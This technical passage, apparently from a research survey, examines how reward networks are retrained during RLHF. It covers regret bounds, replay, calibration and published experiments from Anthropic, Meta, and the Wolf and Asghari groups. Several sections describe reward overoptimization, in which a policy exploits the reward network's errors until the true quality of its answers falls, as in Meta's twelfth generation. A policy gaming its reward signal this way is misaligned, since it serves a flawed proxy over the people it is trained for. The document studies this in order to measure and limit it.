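This much replay would take a lot of compute in RLHF. With 25 streams, the low end of the range used for the results in the table, a run of 3,200 batches would pass 83,200 batches through the network, compared with 14,400 for eight full refits. Three streams would need 12,800, slightly less than the refits, but the image experiments don't show how well so little replay would work for a reward network.

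Calibration gave a smaller gain with almost no extra computation. The method multiplies the network's outputs by one adjustable number before turning them into probabilities. It tests the network on each new batch, then uses that batch to adjust the number, and then to train the weights. On its own, calibration reduced the description length from 103,400 to 100,700 nats on CIFAR-100 and from 2.33 million to 2.27 million nats on ImageNet. In a reward network, the same adjustment would correct overconfidence without changing the ranking of any two answers.

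Bornschein and colleagues made all their predictions with a moving average of the network's weights. They report that averaging consistently helped but give no separate figure for its effect. Online-to-batch theory covers averaged predictions, not averaged weights, so for deep networks the benefit is an empirical finding.

### Shuffled data and data in time order

Bornschein and colleagues shuffled their main datasets, so every new image came from the same distribution as the old ones, whatever the network had predicted. Low next-step loss on such data shows that a network generalizes well at every stage of training, but it can't show how well the network predicts on inputs chosen in response to its mistakes.

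They also ran one experiment on data in time order. The CLOC dataset contains about 39 million photos, and they could download and decode about 37 million of them. The task is to predict where each photo was taken. A ResNet-50 with replay had a next-step error rate of about 60%, with swings of about ten points. Conventional training, which ignores the order, has an error rate of 80–90% on held-out photos. Here the best replay strongly favoured recent examples, and calibration mattered even more than on shuffled data.

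*Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki, 2024) improved on this with a transformer that also takes recent photos and their locations as input. Trained from scratch, it reached an average next-step accuracy of 67%, compared with about 37% for the earlier method. A version with pretrained image features but no access to recent examples reached only 19%, so short-term patterns in the stream accounted for much of the gain. A reward network could likewise take recent comparisons as input, but it would benefit only if they helped predict the next one.

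CLOC tests how a network performs under drift but not under feedback, because photographers don't choose their next picture based on the network's errors. RLHF, however, trains the policy to produce answers that the reward network scores too highly.

### Regret and the information in the weights

A recent theorem connects prequential regret to the complexity of the trained network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, define regret as $L_{\text{preq}} - \hat L$, where $\hat L$ is the final network's total log loss on its own training labels. Let $X$ be all the inputs, $Y$ all the labels and $\theta$ the final weights. The theorem assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as they have given only $X$ and $\theta$:

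$$Q_\theta(Y\mid X) \ge P(Y\mid X,\theta) = \frac{P(\theta\mid X,Y)\,P(Y\mid X)}{P(\theta\mid X)}.$$

The equality is Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

$$\mathbb E\big[L_{\text{preq}} - \hat L\big] \;\ge\; \underbrace{I(\theta;Y\mid X)}_{\text{label information in the weights}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb E\Big[\log\frac{P(Y\mid X)}{Q_{\text{preq}}(Y\mid X)}\Big]}_{\text{excess next-step loss over the truth}},$$

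where $Q_{\text{preq}}$ is the product of the next-step predictions. If training is deterministic, the first term is the average length of an ideal code for the weights, given the inputs.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the second term, the one that matters for an online oracle, and a team can estimate this limit from training runs. But the limit is loose for preference data. A reward network that memorizes its labels has $\hat L$ close to zero, so the regret includes all the rater noise. Where the true reward gap is 1, this noise adds 0.58 nats per comparison, and the limit grows linearly with the number of comparisons. If the network doesn't fit its labels closely, the theorem's assumption may fail.

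In experiments with 540 networks on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the regret and the gap between training and test loss. They also found correlations above 0.9 on CIFAR-100. All the data were independent. Their formal bound on test error for deterministic training adds nothing to this evidence, because it includes a term for encoding which examples were in the training set. That term alone is so large that the bound can't rule out an error on every test example.

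### Measuring regret on preference labels

A team could apply the method of Donoway and colleagues to a stream of comparisons, with a change to allow for adaptively chosen pairs:

1. Keep the comparisons in the order in which raters labelled them. Shuffling would hide the policy's shifts.
2. Before the network trains on a batch, record its log loss on every comparison in that batch. Between refits, the frozen network makes all the predictions.
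3. Withhold a random tenth of each batch from all training.
4. At the end of the run, compute the final network's loss on the withheld comparisons and subtract it from the losses recorded earlier. Plot the running total of the differences, multiplied by ten.

The withheld comparisons are needed because the final network has trained on all the others, so its loss on those is too low. They must come from every batch because pairs from early and late policies may differ in difficulty.

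The measurement would be precise enough to be useful. For predictions close to the truth, the variance of the difference in log loss is about twice its mean. If the excess averages 0.01 nats over 25,600 comparisons, the 2,560 withheld ones would have a total excess of about 26 nats, with a standard deviation of about 7. With simulated raters whose choice probabilities are known, a team could compute the sum of squared errors exactly, without the subtraction.

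For an online oracle, the plotted regret curve should keep flattening. If regret grows like $\log T$, each doubling of the data adds the same amount. If it grows like $\sqrt T$, four times as much data doubles the total. If the curve rises in a straight line, the error per comparison isn't shrinking.

With periodic retraining, a plot of cumulative excess loss would consist of roughly straight segments, one for each period in which the policy and reward network are fixed. The slope of each segment is the reward network's average excess loss on that policy's answers. Suppose the slope starts at 0.02 nats per comparison and each period has 25,600 comparisons. If every new policy brings the slope back to 0.02, the total after eight periods is about 4,100 nats, and regret grows linearly even if every refit fits its own data perfectly. If the slope in period $m$ is instead $0.02/m$, the total is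 about 1,400 nats and grows logarithmically.

Even if the curve flattens, the final network could share errors with the earlier ones, which the curve would not show because they cancel in the subtraction. The curve would also cover only one sequence of queries. Repeating the run with a weaker KL penalty would be a harder test, because the policy could change more between refits.

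## Language-model reward networks retrained during RLHF

Nobody seems to have published a full record of a reward network's next-step loss during RLHF. But several teams have described how they retrain these networks, and a report from Meta gives reward networks' accuracy on comparisons they had not yet trained on.

### Schedules that developers have described

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an early schedule at Anthropic of roughly weekly updates for about five weeks. In each iteration, crowdworkers compared answers from the newest policies. The team mixed these comparisons with the existing ones, trained a new reward network on the mixture, and then trained a new policy. This amounts to retraining from scratch on all data. They call it "online" RLHF but note that their usage is unusual,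 because they train a new model each time instead of updating the same one.

The team typically trained its reward networks for only one pass through the comparisons. The argument for the in-sample guarantee requires a training loss close to the minimum, which a single pass is not designed to reach. One pass is closer to online-to-batch conversion, except that the team used the final weights rather than an average of all the intermediate predictions.

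The last network predicted 74% of held-out choices between answers from the initial model, but only 67% of choices between answers from the RLHF policies. The lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a larger error, since choices between two good answers are harder to predict even with a perfect network. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one reward network on 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each stage of the project. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second network, so comparisons from later policies were more useful than the same number of old ones.

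Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward networks start from Llama 3.1 70B and train on all comparisons collected up to a given date. The paper lists four such networks from September to December 2024, between 25 and 41 days apart. The policy also starts from Llama 3.1, and its training prompts come partly from recent user traffic.

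*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that updates the policy twice and the reward network once in each round. The reward network learns from comparisons between the updated policy and the previous one.

### Accuracy on the next batch

Nie and colleagues tested each reward network on the batches in its training data and on later ones. In static comparisons, annotators judged the last answers in existing conversations. In interactive comparisons, they chatted with the character and judged its answers as they went.

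| New batch | Static, before training on it | Static, after | Interactive, before | Interactive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 2024 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 2024 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The "before" columns are next-step measurements, but of accuracy instead of log loss. On new interactive comparisons, the networks did little better than chance.

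These figures also give a lower bound on the squared error. When a network favours the wrong answer in a pair with true win probability $f^*$, it loses $|2f^*-1|$ in expected accuracy, and its predicted probability is off by at least half that amount. Averaging over pairs gives

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big] \;\ge\; \Big(\frac{\text{accuracy shortfall}}{2}\Big)^2,$$

where the shortfall is relative to the best possible predictor. The retrained network can't be more accurate than that predictor, so the improvement after retraining is a cautious estimate of the shortfall. For static comparisons, the mean squared error on the new batch was therefore at least 0.0056 in October, 0.0071 in November and 0.0038 in December. If it stayed near these levels, the total next-input error would grow linearly. Three batches are too few to establish a trend.

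This calculation assumes that the "after" scores come from held-out comparisons. Nie and colleagues call the combined data an evaluation set but don't explain how they split the batches. If the scores include training comparisons, memorization could account for some of the improvement.

Changes in the policy probably explain only part of the error. The September network scored 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three static batches, so its accuracy did not fall as the policy moved further away. Each batch may have had its own mix of prompts, annotators and answer styles, and an online oracle would have to handle those differences too.

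Refitting on all data preserved what the networks had learned from older batches. On the September static batch, the September network was 72.5% accurate and the December network was 74.2% accurate.

Label noise can also hide real improvement from a team that measures next-step accuracy on single labels. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training on these judgments barely changed accuracy on labels from a single random annotator, which stayed between 59% and 60% for networks that score one answer at a time. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

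In the twelfth generation, policy training went too far between refits. On user traffic, the reward network scored the new model's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in a week-long randomized test on users, Meta's measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now try to keep this win rate below 65%. The rule limits how far the policy can exploit the reward network's errors, though it does not appear in any regret theorem.

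### Iterated RLHF with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues compare refitting the reward network on all data with refitting it on the latest batch. The policy is a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. In each of four iterations, it generates pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the large judge picks the better answer in each pair. Each reward network is trained for five passes through its data. The policy is then trained for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

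During policy training, the experimenters regularly measured what they call the gold reward, the judge's average score for the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions. Overoptimization occurs when the reward network's score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. The experimenters used eight random seeds for most settings and four for the setting that refits on only the latest comparisons.

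| Training data | Comparisons in the fourth fit | Corresponding schedule | Result in the fourth iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets together | 4,000 | FALCON's refit on all data | highest gold reward, especially at KL divergences of 50–200 nats |
| Latest dataset | 1,000 | FALCON+'s refit on the latest epoch, with equal epochs | lower, but positive even at high KL |
| Equal sample from every dataset | 1,000 | none | slightly better than the latest dataset |

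Wolf and colleagues plot the gold rewards but don't list their values. In the first iteration, the gold reward became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. At that distance, a typical answer is about $10^{87}$ times as likely under the trained policy as under the original one. In the fourth iteration, the gold reward didn't collapse in this way under any of the three data strategies.

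The ranking agrees with the weekly-schedule calculation for FALCON. Most of the benefit here probably comes from having four times as many comparisons, because when the number stayed at 1,000, mixing old data with new was only slightly better than using the new data alone. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues compared a mixture with old data alone and found that the mixture was clearly better. Together, the two experiments suggest that a reward network needs some recent comparisons, and that older ones help mainly by adding to the total.

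Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward networks instead of the old data, training each new network on only the latest comparisons. The policy optimized the networks' average score, their lowest score, or the score of a single network with averaged weights. For networks with 70 million parameters, averaging scores gave no significant gain over using the latest network, and averaging weights did about as well. With 160 million parameters, the average score and the lowest score came close to the refit on all data by the fourth iteration. Online-to-batch theory does not cover these averages because each network learned from a different policy's answers.

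The experimenters compared the reward network with the judge in more detail by rescaling both sets of scores to the same mean and variance and measuring how much their distributions differed. In every iteration, the difference grew again at high KL divergence, which a fresh-data guarantee does not rule out.

Retraining the reward network did not always correct a policy that had already gone wrong. When each iteration continued from the previous policy, the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth iterations. Wolf and colleagues attribute this failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too similar. Comparisons between similar answers also give the next reward network little information about alternatives. Restarting the policy from its original weights was the most reliable option.

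Performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are later trained on, offers another theory of retraining. A reward network is performatively stable if the team can optimize a policy against it, collect new comparisons, retrain, and get the same network back. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable network if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough when the network changes. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally violates the last condition, since a small change in rewards can lead to a very different policy. The loss of a deep network is also not strongly convex in its weights. Even a stable network could underrate a good answer that its policy never produces, so stability would not guarantee low regret.

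### Periodic and incremental updates with Gemma

Asghari and colleagues tested larger models on more data. They used 200,000 unique training prompts in random order and a judge based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each comparison, the judge calculated a win probability from the Bradley-Terry model and sampled its choice using that probability. They evaluated each policy on 1,000 other prompts. A policy's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer to the starting policy's, when both policies always pick the most likely next token.

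| Version | Source of the answers | Reward network | Policy | Pair for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | starting policy | one fit at the end | one training run at the end | two random answers |
| Periodic | policy from the last refit | restarts every 400 batches, on all data | restarts at every refit | two random answers |
| Online | current policy | one update per batch | continues from its current weights | two random answers out of sixteen |
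| Information-directed | current policy | the same, plus an ensemble | as in the online version | the most uncertain pair out of sixteen |

All three alternatives did much better than the offline version. The information-directed version did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate that the offline version reached with 200,000. The paper shows the win rates only as curves.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, with one million choices matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement. They fit each curve with

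$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\Big(\frac na\Big)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula assumes that the win rate eventually approaches 100%. If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 choices and 1,000-fold at one million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed version as for the offline one. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many choices as there were training prompts.

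The experiment provides little evidence about whether incremental updates are better than refits, because the periodic and online versions differ in other ways. The online version continues training the same policy, uses more answer pairs for each policy update, and favours the pairs with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It also adds a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. Without the nudge, online training eventually made the policy much worse unless the team lowered the learning rate. A change to the policy update alone could therefore determine which version performs better.

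Other comparisons allow clearer conclusions. The offline and periodic versions use nearly the same update rules, so the periodic version's advantage probably comes from collecting answers from improved policies. The online and information-directed versions update their main reward estimate the same way. The information-directed version also replaces the linear output layer with a small neural network, but Asghari and colleagues report that this change didn't help the other versions. The information-directed version's advantage over the online version therefore probably comes from choosing more informative pairs of answers.

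Their two reward updates, "refit" and "incremental", are also more alike than their names suggest. The paper describes a periodic refit as one pass through the accumulated comparisons, with one optimizer step per batch. If the refit takes the batches in their original order and uses the same learning rate, it reaches the same weights as an incremental learner on the same data. The only difference would then be how many comparisons each network predicts before it learns from them. In practice, the team developed the settings for each version separately.

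FALCON's theorem assumes that each refit on all the data is exact, which a single training pass does not achieve. The warm-start gap seen in image networks came from repeated passes through the data, so it may not appear when a network is trained on each comparison only once.

### Epistemic reward models from 2024

The information-directed version builds on earlier work with epistemic neural networks, which represent uncertainty by making several predictions for the same input. If these predictions disagree, more data could probably improve them.

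Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used a simpler setup in which the language model, Gemini Nano, never changed. Their reward model consisted of ten small networks that took the language model's last-layer features as input. For each prompt, the learner drew 100 answers and picked two to compare. After every 32 comparisons, it updated the small networks by SGD on random examples from a buffer of the latest 3,200.

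Dwaracherla and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the pair. Double Thompson sampling picks two members of the ensemble at random and pairs the answers that each scores highest. After about 3,000 comparisons, it performed as well as random pairs did after 30,000. Picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked very well at first but later fell far behind. The win rates of all methods eventually levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward models, although the fixed buffer may also have contributed.

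This setup comes closest to meeting the theory's conditions. Prompts are drawn at random from one fixed dataset, and the features never change. The inputs are also smoothed in the sense of Block and colleagues, with a factor of at most 9,900 for a pair chosen from 100 answers. Foster and Rakhlin's bound for training only a linear last layer nearly covers this case, but it doesn't apply because the small networks have hidden layers and use a buffer of recent data.

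The tests also indicate that two reward models with the same regression error on the next comparison may differ in how well they guide exploration. After 40,000 comparisons, a single network and the ensemble had similar log loss on individual comparisons, but the ensemble did much better at predicting pairs of comparisons jointly, which requires a model to represent how the answer to one question bears on another.

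In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced SEA, which trains an ensemble of small reward networks on top of a frozen transformer and also updates the language model after each batch of comparisons. They tested it on summarization with Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as online training with random pairs.

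Their ablations separate some of the factors that Asghari and colleagues changed together. In tests with the smallest model, choosing informative pairs helped even when the rest of the method stayed the same. Training the policy on the ensemble's own judgments as well helped further. A version with a fixed policy, similar to that of Dwaracherla and colleagues, stopped improving once its reward model had converged. All the versions with a reward model updated it incrementally, so these tests don't compare incremental updates with refits either.

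Liu and colleagues also measured the quality of the answers shown for comparison separately from the quality of the final policy. Double Thompson sampling produced the best answers during learning, and picking the most uncertain pair produced the worst. Picking the most uncertain pair improved the final policy more efficiently than double Thompson sampling did, but pairing a promising answer with one that would be informative to compare against it worked best.

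Decision regret includes the reward lost on answers shown during learning. The win rates in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* measure the policy at various points in training, not the sixteen-sample selection that produces the queries, so they do not show how much reward the information-directed version loses while it explores.

### Which oracle conditions the procedures meet

The first four conditions in the table come from the theorems for offline oracles, and the last one from the definition of an online oracle.

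| Procedure | Independent prompts | Known action probabilities | Exploration | Known error bound | Evaluation before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | no, conversations include earlier answers | computable for sampled answers | several policies at once | no | not reported |
| Nie and colleagues | no, selected from changing traffic | no, some answers are rewrites | pool of policies, plus rewrites | no | yes, as accuracy |
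| Wolf and colleagues | reused instructions | yes | random sampling | no | partly, through gold rewards |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | nearly | yes | random sampling | no | not reported |
| Asghari and colleagues, online | nearly | yes | random sampling | no | not reported |
| Asghari and colleagues, information-directed | nearly | hard to compute | most uncertain pair | no | not reported |
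| Dwaracherla and colleagues | yes | hard to compute for selected pairs | several rules | no | not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | yes | hard to compute | Thompson sampling | no | not reported |

When RLHF uses conversations rather than single prompts, the prompt for each new answer includes the model's earlier answers, so the prompt distribution changes whenever the policy does. In a randomized test by Nie and colleagues, training the policy on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more engagement depth than training on prompts from older models. They also remove near-duplicate prompts and limit each character's share of the data, which makes the data more varied but no longer an independent sample of user traffic.

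Reusing prompts also breaks independence. In Wolf and colleagues' algorithm, every iteration uses the same list of instructions, so later policies depend on earlier labels for those instructions. Even refitting on only the latest dataset therefore doesn't meet FALCON+'s requirement for fresh, independent contexts.

A language model's probability for a sampled answer is easy to calculate as the product of its token probabilities. But *FALCON+* requires the probabilities to come from inverse gap weighting, which none of these procedures uses. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* describes standard sampling as passive because it relies only on the policy's own randomness. Sampling each token from the five most likely, as Asghari and colleagues do, gives zero probability to any answer that contains a lower-ranked token.

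In the theory of greedy sampling, a strong KL penalty could replace deliberate exploration, but the penalties here are very weak. Bai and colleagues multiply the KL divergence by 0.001 ($\eta = 1{,}000$) and suspect that they could have left it out. Wolf and colleagues multiply it by 0.0001 ($\eta = 10{,}000$). If rewards span a range of 1, the factor $e^{2\eta}$ in the regret bound is at least $10^{868}$ at these weights.

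No team in the table had an error bound that FALCON+ could use, or a proof that its reward network would predict well on every sequence of queries. Asghari and colleagues report only win rates, although they could have computed the exact next-input error on their sequence because their judge calculates every true win probability.
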